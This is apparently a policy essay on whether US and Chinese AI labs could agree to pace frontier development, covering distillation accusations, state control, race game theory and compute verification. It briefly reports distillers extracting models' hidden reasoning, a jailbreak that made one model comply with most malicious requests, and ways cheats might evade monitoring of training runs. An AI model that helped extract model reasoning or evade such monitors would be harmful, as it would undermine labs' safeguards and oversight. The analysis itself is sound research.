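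Two other facts make the accusations more credible. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other, separately found Moonshot trying to extract hidden reasoning at about the same time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also reports one distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, which fits what Kratsios said. But neither company is neutral, because both want Washington to keep chip controls or act against copying.

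The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a Chinese lab gained. Anthropic acknowledges that the resellers who provide access mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so some of the traffic may come from ordinary programmers who can't buy Claude legally. EconoTimes notes that none of the disclosures measures how much Chinese AI owes to distillation. It is reasonable to believe that several Chinese labs copied from American models in breach of the terms of service, but nobody has published evidence that would settle the much larger claim that copying is the core of their strategy.

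The accusations can hinder agreements even if they are false, as long as American labs believe them. An American lab that thinks Moonshot ran thousands of fake accounts won't let Moonshot test an unreleased model, and it will doubt any promise about the pace of development that it can't check. The accusations interfere less with warnings about dangerous agents, because a lab can send a warning without giving the recipient access to anything.

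### Bans on access

Anthropic had cut off Chinese customers before it made these accusations. In September 2025 it extended its ban on sales in China to companies anywhere in the world that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported country. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could no longer buy Claude legally. Anthropic's reason had more to do with the state than with the companies' honesty, as it argued that the law in such countries can oblige companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate.

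The ban reduces the everyday contact through which companies learn how much to trust each other. It also makes the distillation figures harder to interpret, because any Chinese company that uses Claude now has to hide its identity, whether it wants to copy the model or just write software with it.

In October Anthropic said early results showed that its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If that holds up, copying will matter less to both sides, and the quarrel may eventually become less bitter.

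### Feuds among Western labs

Western labs don't trust each other much. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He sued the company and Altman in 2024, claiming that they had betrayed its founding promise to develop AI as a nonprofit for the public's benefit. OpenAI denied this. Musk then led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and its board refused. OpenAI countersued in 2025, accusing him of harassing the company to slow it down for his own gain.

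The lawsuit raises doubts about whether labs can rely on each other's word, since it concerns whether OpenAI keeps its commitments when they become burdensome. Musk has an interest in the answer because his company xAI competes with OpenAI. In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied this.

Poaching has caused resentment elsewhere. Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers in 2025, and Altman complained that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic had left OpenAI a few years earlier, partly because they disagreed with its direction.

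None of this has stopped the companies from dealing with one another. Musk and Altman endorsed Amodei's essay on the same day despite their lawsuits. Anthropic has agreed to what it calls a "compute partnership" with SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. Anthropic's safety testing with OpenAI also continued despite their quarrel over access to Claude.

American labs can take their bitter feuds with each other to court. When xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing secrets, a judge can order both companies to hand over documents and make witnesses testify under oath. Anthropic has no comparable way to prove its case against Alibaba. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies lobbied Washington instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Even a clear law might not help much, since the servers and engineers are in China.

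Courts could enforce a lawful pacing agreement even between American labs that dislike each other, though they can't create goodwill. A lab that has spent two years in litigation may be less willing to take a risk on its opponent.

### What Beijing can make a lab do

American officials often argue that a Chinese lab's promise is worth little because the Communist Party can override it. Chinese law gives this argument some support. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to hand over data when the police or state security need it for an investigation or to protect national security. It also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval.

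These laws are a serious obstacle to sharing models or test results, because a Chinese lab couldn't credibly promise to keep an American lab's secrets from its own government. They are less relevant to a limit on pace, because they let the state demand information but don't govern how fast a company trains its models. There also appears to be no public case of Beijing using either law to take a model from an AI lab or to make a lab break a safety commitment.

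The Party has people inside companies too. Its constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever three or more members work, and China's company law requires firms to provide the conditions for one. State-backed investors hold 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. These arrangements let the Party learn what a company is doing and make its wishes known. Outsiders know much less about how often the Party overrules managers, and nobody has shown that it has done so over AI safety.

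Other kinds of control have visibly affected AI companies. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear they might reveal secrets or be detained. The Information reported that DeepSeek had kept some employees' passports. If these reports are right, a Chinese lab would struggle to send staff to test an American model, even if both companies wanted to.

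At the end of 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, which makes AI agents, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Beijing also blocked this sale, even though Manus's Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore before the deal. Manus isn't a frontier lab, since it builds its products on other companies' models, but the case is good evidence that the Chinese government will stop a private deal with an American company when it thinks China could lose technology.

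China controls what labs release to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, companies need approval before release, and much of the review concerns whether the model gives politically acceptable answers. The rules don't apply to models that a lab develops without offering them to the Chinese public, so they wouldn't by themselves slow down training. But because the officials and procedures already exist, Beijing could enforce a safety test more easily than Washington could.

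One episode suggests that state pressure can slow a lab by accident. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek had to delay the model and go back to training on Nvidia's chips.

The distillation advisory is limited evidence of state control. According to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, it described Chinese labs as acting "likely with Chinese government awareness", but a government can know about copying without ordering it. If Beijing has as much control as American officials believe, it could have stopped the practice and chose not to. If it couldn't have, a treaty signed by China would constrain Chinese labs less than those officials assume.

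### What Washington can make a lab do

The American government has also interfered with labs' plans. In June 2026, export rules forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models for several weeks. Neither its customers nor its rivals had a say. The rules were meant to control who got the technology, but they took a frontier product off the market faster than any agreement between labs has.

The dispute over military use came closer to forcing a lab to break a promise. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human control. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated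 with suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately.

A Chinese lab watching this could reasonably doubt that an American company's promise to slow down would survive an order from the White House. Yet Anthropic refused publicly and sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation. DeepSeek would be very unlikely to sue the Chinese defence ministry. American labs therefore have more room to resist their government, but that room is limited, because courts tend to defer to presidents on national security and a lab may lose a lot of business before it wins its case.

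The US government can also hold a lab to its public promises. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the law against deceiving consumers, and it has long treated a company's broken privacy promises as deception. It could apply the same reasoning to a lab that advertised a safety practice and secretly dropped it. In September the commission confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, though it may find no such deception. Labs can also protect themselves from this kind of enforcement by promising less.

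So state power can make a lab's promise worthless or binding, depending on what the government wants. While Beijing wants its labs to catch up, a private pledge from Moonshot to slow down is weak, however sincere its founder may be. If Beijing accepted a limit, it could impose it on every Chinese lab quickly and with little risk of a lawsuit. To do the same, the White House would probably need Congress to pass a law, and might then have to defend that law in court. Needing Beijing's consent makes an agreement on pace harder to reach, but that consent would also make the agreement more reliable, as long as Beijing still wanted the limit.

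### Laws that need no pact

Some governments already impose duties on frontier labs without waiting for rivals to agree. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. A developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, though a lab can still rewrite its framework if it publishes and explains the change. Illinois has also chosen to regulate frontier developers through a statute, SB 315.

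State laws like these give American labs some common safety standards without any antitrust risk, but they don't limit how fast the labs develop AI. They are also hard to enforce against a Chinese lab that has no staff or assets in the United States and simply publishes its model's weights.

The European Union's AI Act reaches further, covering any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so OpenAI and DeepSeek have the same duties there. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover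 or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

The EU AI Act is the nearest thing to a common safety standard for American and Chinese labs, and neither Washington nor Beijing had to consent to it. Its duties apply whether or not a lab signs the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese lab was among the first signatories.

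Enforcing the Act against a Chinese lab may be harder than the text suggests. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights from elsewhere. A lab that earns little in Europe has little to lose by ignoring a fine or leaving. The Act also mainly governs models that reach the European market, so the Commission has little power over a model that a lab trains in California or Hangzhou and keeps for its own research.

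## How the American lead changes the incentives to slow down

Europe can regulate the models that reach its market, but only Washington and Beijing can order the leading labs to slow their training. President Trump is reluctant to do so. The day after Amodei's first essay, a reporter in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He said there could be guardrails but named none, and suggested that winning would help with the risks.

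Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 8 September that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and that America's defence budget would not protect it, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reports that in June Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI and argued that Beijing was willing to talk because America led.

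The argument for keeping the American lead is that a capable enough model could give its owner a military advantage, for instance in breaking into computers, before the other side had time to respond. A country that slowed down while its rival cheated might therefore never recover. Staying ahead would let the United States slow down later and give Beijing a reason to negotiate.

The case for racing rests on a weak assumption, that whoever finishes first will control what it has built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage as a key question, and adds that fear of such an outcome could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners. It cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative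 were falling behind.

### Anthropic's case for a wider lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published four months before Amodei's essay, makes a more careful argument. It describes two possible futures. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese labs from distilling its models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it does neither, and China trails by a few months or less.

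The argument that the American lead will grow rests mostly on compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With more compute, labs can run more experiments, and they can use better models to help build the next ones, so an early advantage should grow.

The company thinks that when the American lead is narrow, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. It also thinks Chinese labs are less careful. It says only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and it cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

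Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. Unlike Trump, the company rejects the idea that the race has a finish line and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". If that is correct, a country that falls a few months behind can recover, and "whoever wins AI wins" is misleading.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as putting speed first, which means a country prioritizes both avoiding slowing itself down and slowing its competitors. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Trump's position fits both priorities. Amodei's September plan would still slow competitors but accepts some slowing of the United States, so it isn't racing in this sense, although the Chinese government sees little difference.

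### What a bigger prize does to an agreement

An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the prize matters. In it, two sides have promised each other they will slow down, and their payoffs depend on whether they do.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. But suppose the honest side catches a cheat with probability d and goes back to racing, so that the cheat gets only 1. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − d) + d, or 5 − 4d, on average. Keeping the promise is worth 3, so it is the better choice when d is greater than 1/2.

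If the prize for racing alone rises from 5 to 7, cheating is worth 7 − 6d, so the probability of detection, d, must exceed 2/3 to deter it. With a prize of 21, d must exceed 9/10. Late detection also raises the threshold. If the cheat gains enough of a head start to keep 2 points after being caught, d must exceed 2/3 even with the original prize of 5. At that same prize, a fine that leaves a caught cheat with nothing lowers the threshold to 2/5.

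The smaller prize seems to fit two Western labs better. If OpenAI secretly outpaced Anthropic, it would win customers and investors, but American law would still protect Anthropic, which could hire, sue or catch up. A statute could also impose fines for cheating. The prize might be much larger if AI were about to improve itself so fast that the loser could never recover. A company preparing to sell shares may also care a great deal about even a short lead.

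Two states have more to fear, because no higher authority will protect the loser. Taken literally, Bessent's remark implies a prize so large that almost no inspection system would be good enough. Amodei similarly said the economic and military advantages of supremacy were so great that any agreement with China would need extremely strict verification, which might take years to build, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge avertismentele privind pericolele AI şi spune că riscurile sunt exagerate*.

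But the example leaves out the chance that racing causes a disaster that also harms the side that cheats. Suppose the prize is 7, and any race carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe worth −20 to both sides. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 × 7 − 0.15 × 20 = 2.95, slightly less than the 3 for keeping the promise, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Two governments that feared losing control enough could therefore manage with weaker inspections, while a president who thinks the danger is a hoax would need very strong ones.

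### What the formal models find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

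When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.25, the leader takes only a quarter of full precautions, and the risk of disaster is 75%. Doubling the lead reduces the risk to 50%, which supports Anthropic's view that a comfortable lead allows the leader to be careful. Halving the enmity has the same effect, so a policy that doubled both the American lead and the hostility between the two countries would not reduce the risk.

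The number of competitors also affects the risk. If no team knows its own capability or the others', and capability matters about as much as cutting corners, the risk at full enmity is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. An agreement that made four Western labs behave like one team would therefore reduce the risk considerably, even if a Chinese lab stayed outside it.

Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that more information can increase the risk of disaster. In the same two-team case, the risk rises from one half to two thirds if each team can see the other's capability. But the teams in their model choose a safety level once, can't react to what a rival does later, and can't make agreements. The model also limits how bad a disaster can be, so that at full enmity a team considers it no worse than a rival's victory.

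Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, drop that last restriction. They model two states that each choose between racing to artificial superintelligence and pausing. Four quantities determine the result:

- the gap in capability between the two states
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
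- the cost of losing control, measured against the value of winning safely
- uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and how much capability it takes

In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Sinha's column in The New Indian Express calls this figure a survey median, but the researchers chose it after looking at several surveys. A state that "pauses" can still win, but more slowly and with full precautions, so pausing is closer to slowing down than to stopping completely.

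Four outcomes are possible. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the follower races. "Trust" is an assurance game, in which each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

The appendix gives formulas for how bad each state must think a loss of control would be before it pauses. The table applies them to the winner-takes-all case with low uncertainty (0.1 in the model's units). A value of 2 means a state must think losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good before it pauses.

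| Lead | Leader pauses if follower does | Leader pauses even if follower races | Follower pauses if leader does | Follower pauses even if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Small (0.1) | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| Large (0.3) | Always | Always | 3.9 | 17.8 |

A wider lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. The follower would probably lose if both took full precautions, but it can improve its odds by racing while the leader pauses. With the large lead, doing so raises its chance of winning from about 5% to 18%.

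A large American lead helps the second step of Amodei's plan, a slowdown among democracies, because a leader far enough ahead can slow down whatever China does and still probably win. But it makes an agreement with China harder, because both sides have to want a pause. In the model, two equal states can agree to pause when each puts the cost at 1.6 or more, but with the large lead the follower has to put it at 3.9 or more. Anthropic expects the opposite, that talks with China will go best when America is far ahead.

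Sinha describes Amodei's essay as a plan for Subversion and correctly notes that, in the model, Subversion ends when the follower becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. But Amodei wants democracies to slow down partly because he doubts China will agree to, and the lead does help them do that. Reducing the winner's advantage would make agreement easier for both sides. If it falls from 1 to 0.7, the follower's requirement at the large lead drops from 3.9 to about 2.5. Promises to share the benefits of AI might reduce the advantage, if Beijing believed them.

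Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid, so a pause may be closer than people assume. Their evidence is thin, consisting mostly of open letters, American polls and steps taken by governments between 2023 and 2025, including Biden's rescinded executive order on AI. They include very little about the Chinese government's fears and don't account for a president who dismisses the danger. In their model, each state chooses only once, and both consider losing control equally bad. The paper has not been peer-reviewed.

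*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe is. The two models differ on whether holding back makes a country safer. A country that stops while its rival deploys a dangerous system suffers the same disaster, so a larger disaster doesn't necessarily give it more reason to stop. In the Leuven model, by contrast, a careful leader can still win and prevent the disaster. That is plausible for a country well ahead but much less so for one behind.

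### A race that takes time

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two profit-seeking firms that can change how fast they improve their AI models at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm can improve its models at full speed. While the best model is ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove this risk immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until safety research catches up.

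The firms race when the risk of disaster is low. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer stable. For example, suppose two firms are tied and their models are exactly as advanced as safety research allows. If racing would raise their profits by 8% a year, and safety research moves at half of full speed, pacing is better for both once the risk exceeds about 4% a year.

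In this model the firms can keep to a slower pace without a contract or a regulator, because each knows the other will respond if it speeds up. That would avoid much of the antitrust problem, provided the firms had no understanding with each other. But the slower pace is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, since it may build a large lead before its rival can react. In Armstrong's model such secrecy helps, because no firm can react to another's progress. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can react is more realistic for labs that watch one another for years.

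Fudenberg and Koh say their results might also apply to the United States and China. The results fit countries less well than companies, because they assume that both firms gain when both advance equally. That is reasonable for two companies in a growing market, but a government that sees every Chinese advance as a military threat may not feel better off when both countries have stronger models.

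*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which two players choose between safe development, which moves them one step, and unsafe development, which moves them a step and a half. The player who gets furthest wins a prize, but a winner who took more risks is more likely to lose everything. The main finding is that falling behind drives players towards unsafe development, which matches the Leuven model's prediction that a follower is harder to restrain. The experiment is less informative about a shared catastrophe, because a setback harms only the player who suffers it.

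### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead are rough and measure different things. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, whose lab competes with the Chinese labs, judged them to be about six months behind, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. In May Anthropic wrote that American systems were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese models and called such estimates necessarily uncertain.

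Comparing released models can overstate or understate the American lead. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for months in 2026, so the models Americans could buy from it were less capable than its best. Anthropic says Chinese labs increasingly keep their best models proprietary.

The gap in chips is much larger than the gap in models. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that, with stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If compute matters as much as Anthropic believes, Chinese labs should be further behind than they are. Anthropic says this is because they copy American models and still get American chips, by smuggling them or renting them in data centers abroad. It cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is legal because the law covers the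 sale of chips, not remote access. Chinese engineers may also need less compute than Anthropic thinks, in which case closing these routes would widen the American lead by less than Anthropic hopes.

### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose American labs are L months ahead and slow to a fraction s of full speed, while Chinese labs carry on as before. The lead shrinks by 1 − s months every month, so it lasts L/(1 − s) months. In that time the Americans make the progress they would have made in sL/(1 − s) months at full speed, so slowing down gives them exactly L extra months to make it. A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer, but the extra time is still L months.

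The table uses leads of four and seven months, on either side of Hassabis's estimate.

| Lead | American speed | Lead lasts | Progress made, in months at full speed | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Half | 8 months | 4 | 4 months |
| 4 months | Three quarters | 16 months | 12 | 4 months |
| 7 months | Half | 14 months | 7 | 7 months |
| 7 months | Three quarters | 28 months | 21 | 7 months |

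Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Without China's cooperation, the United States can delay by at most the length of its lead without falling behind, so a lead of four or seven months is too short. It would need a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is also the lead Anthropic wants by 2028, and would have to use up all of it, finishing level with China. If Washington insisted on staying four months ahead, a seven-month lead would allow a delay of only three months.

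Amodei nevertheless claims that pacing needn't sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". That can be true only if China slows down as well, which it might do without any agreement, because labs that learn by copying have less to copy when the leader slows. If Chinese labs lose half as much speed as American ones, the time gained doubles, to 8 months for a four-month lead and 14 for a seven-month lead. If they lose two thirds as much, it triples, to 12 and 21 months, which is about what Amodei wants. Nobody outside the labs can say what the true proportion is, because there is no good published evidence of how heavily Chinese labs rely on copying.

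Amodei also wants to stop the copying, which complicates this calculation. Chinese labs that can't copy would depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would hold them back less, but they would probably be slower to begin with. If chip controls kept them at three quarters of full American speed, American labs could slow to the same speed and keep their lead indefinitely. This is the most favourable case for combining chip controls with pacing, but it gains time slowly. Each year at that speed would add three months, so gaining an extra year would take four years.

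The size of the lead over China limits what Western labs can achieve by agreeing only with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down together for a few months, and perhaps for a year or more if Chinese labs rely heavily on copying. After that they would have to speed up again, accept that China had caught up, or have an agreement with Beijing in place. In the Leuven model, as the lead shrinks, China demands less in return for such an agreement but Washington demands more, so Beijing may be readiest to sign when an American president is least willing to.

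## Whether compliance can be checked

Even if Washington and Beijing became willing to sign an agreement at the same time, each would want a way to catch the other cheating. Two American labs making an agreement would want the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, describes four ways to break a rule. A developer could lie about a training run it has declared, or describe the run honestly and hope nobody notices that it breaks the rule. It could also do undeclared work, either in a data center that inspectors know about or in one they don't.

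A party that wants to cheat will choose the method that is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centers, a determined cheat would hide a data center and face about a 30% chance of getting caught. Better checks on declared training runs would not raise that chance.

How soon states could check an agreement depends on its subject. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares what states could verify today with what they could after five years of serious effort. States can already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, if the sender accepts that the other side might misuse that knowledge. They can't yet verify rules on what data centers compute, which would include most limits on the pace of AI development, but they probably could after five years. Rules on AI-enabled weapons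 would remain hard to check even then, which suggests the same problem for the understanding Bessent described in November, that humans should take part in military decisions.

The table compares the main methods. The last two columns are rough judgments, since nobody has tried most of these methods between rival labs or countries.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Ready? | Between two American labs | Between the United States and China |
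|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | How a lab trains, tests and uses its models | Work the lab keeps from them or does elsewhere | Yes | Works | Unlikely without much better relations |
| Whistleblowers | Cheating that staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Yes | Works | Works weakly |
| Chip inventories | Who owns how many chips | What the chips are doing | Partly | Works | Works if both sides open their records |
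| Data center inspections | Whether declared chips are there and running | Activity between visits | Yes, for simple visits | Works | Works only with consent |
| Satellites and power records | Large data centers | Small or disguised sites, and what any site computes | Yes | Seldom needed | Works for large sites |
| Hardware that records its use | What kind of work the chips do | Chips without the hardware | In trials | Could work soon | Needs years of development |
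| Checks on declared training runs | Whether a run happened as described | Undeclared runs | In development | Could work soon | Needs a computer both sides trust |

### What people inside a lab can reveal

Embedded evaluators can learn things that no instrument outside a lab could measure, such as when a training run began or which model the researchers are using. An evaluator could have recorded the original start date of the training that Anthropic delayed in the autumn. But evaluators see only what the lab lets them see, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have put some things off limits.

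*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a stronger precedent, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The inspectors work for the government, so the plant can't dismiss them. Congress could send similar inspectors to OpenAI and Anthropic, but China is very unlikely to let American officials work inside DeepSeek, and the United States would probably refuse the same request from China.

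Whistleblower programs need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues call them "implementation-ready". How well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. A secret training run on thousands of chips needs a fairly large team, while a few people could misuse a finished model. Scher suggests paying informants, as the American financial regulator does. The regulator gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

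Scher also proposes offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This might help someone who could leave China, but DeepSeek has reportedly kept some employees' passports. Inspectors could also interview engineers, but they can't easily tell when a frightened or patriotic one is lying. Harack and colleagues think governments could set up such programs fairly quickly, but wouldn't rely on them alone.

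### Finding the chips

Most plans for checking whether a rival country is complying start with chips, because people can count chips but not ideas or data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early scheme with three parts. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep enough records to prove how they had produced the model. Governments would monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

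The supply of new chips is the easiest part to monitor. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could track each new chip from the factory to a registered data center.

Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only about 15%, though it looked just for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is still far more than the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that training a frontier model may take, according to Barnett (2026),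 in *The Closing Window*.

Smuggled chips are a particular problem because they leave few formal records. Anthropic says Chinese labs use them, so an accurate Chinese inventory would have to include chips exported in violation of US law. Beijing might want Washington to promise not to punish the owners.

Labs also rent chips, sometimes abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing cloud providers' records to work out how much compute each customer has used. The providers would have to share information, because a customer could divide its work among several of them. Such audits should be easy in an agreement between two American labs, because their suppliers already know roughly what each lab has bought or rented.

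Satellites can look for data centers without anyone's permission. A site with about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws around 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment. The building can be as small as 2,000 square meters, but few ordinary buildings of that size have cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program used satellite images to find every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample, but none of the smaller ones.

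A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. Small clusters are also hard to identify from electricity records, because many ordinary businesses use as much power. Inspectors would need the utility's cooperation to see those records. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

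Once a site has been found, inspectors could visit it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but says it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. The legal right to inspect may matter less than the political will to use it. Scher notes that the treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which that country can't refuse, yet no member has ever demanded one.

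### Learning what the chips are doing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) says governments would need to know how people use the chips and what the resulting models can do, as well as where the chips are. The institute (MIRI) is the Berkeley research group where Barnett and Scher work, and it has drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

Leading Nvidia chips can already help with checking compliance because they support "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined, in which each side could inspect the code but not the other's data. He thinks the technology is good enough for commercial models, but he doesn't trust it to withstand a determined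 attack by the American or Chinese government.

New recording features would have to go into future chips, and it would take several years for enough of those chips to enter use. Neither country could easily trust chips made by the other, because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. China would have to worry about American spying through the chips, and the United States about false records from Chinese ones.

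Separate devices attached to existing chips avoid much of this problem. They can use simpler technology that both sides can inspect, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them with as little as several months of focused work. The devices might record traffic between chips or measure the power the chips use. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They expect cheats to get around such devices until researchers make substantial progress.

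A trial published in November 2026 gives some reason for optimism that compliance can be checked. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and trained a program to recognize the operator's declared work and raise an alarm when the chip did anything else. The program caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Its training required no examples of cheating. Detectors that learn from such examples can fail against methods they haven't seen, and one earlier detector caught only 43% of one kind of disguised training.

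If the operator corrupts the system's recording of the declared work, the program may miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson tested a single chip training a tiny model, and didn't test an operator who kept adjusting to the detector. At the same false-alarm rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large secret run would need thousands of chips, so inspectors could perhaps look for many alarms at once.

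Larger trials have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the hardware company is building a pilot system on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing is running tests in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in promoting the tools they develop, but the field needs public attempts to break them.

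Checking a declared training run goes further than identifying the kind of work. Harack and colleagues, and Baker and colleagues, describe methods that could fit together roughly as follows:

1. During training, the equipment produces "cryptographic commitments", short codes that fix what the data and program were without revealing them.
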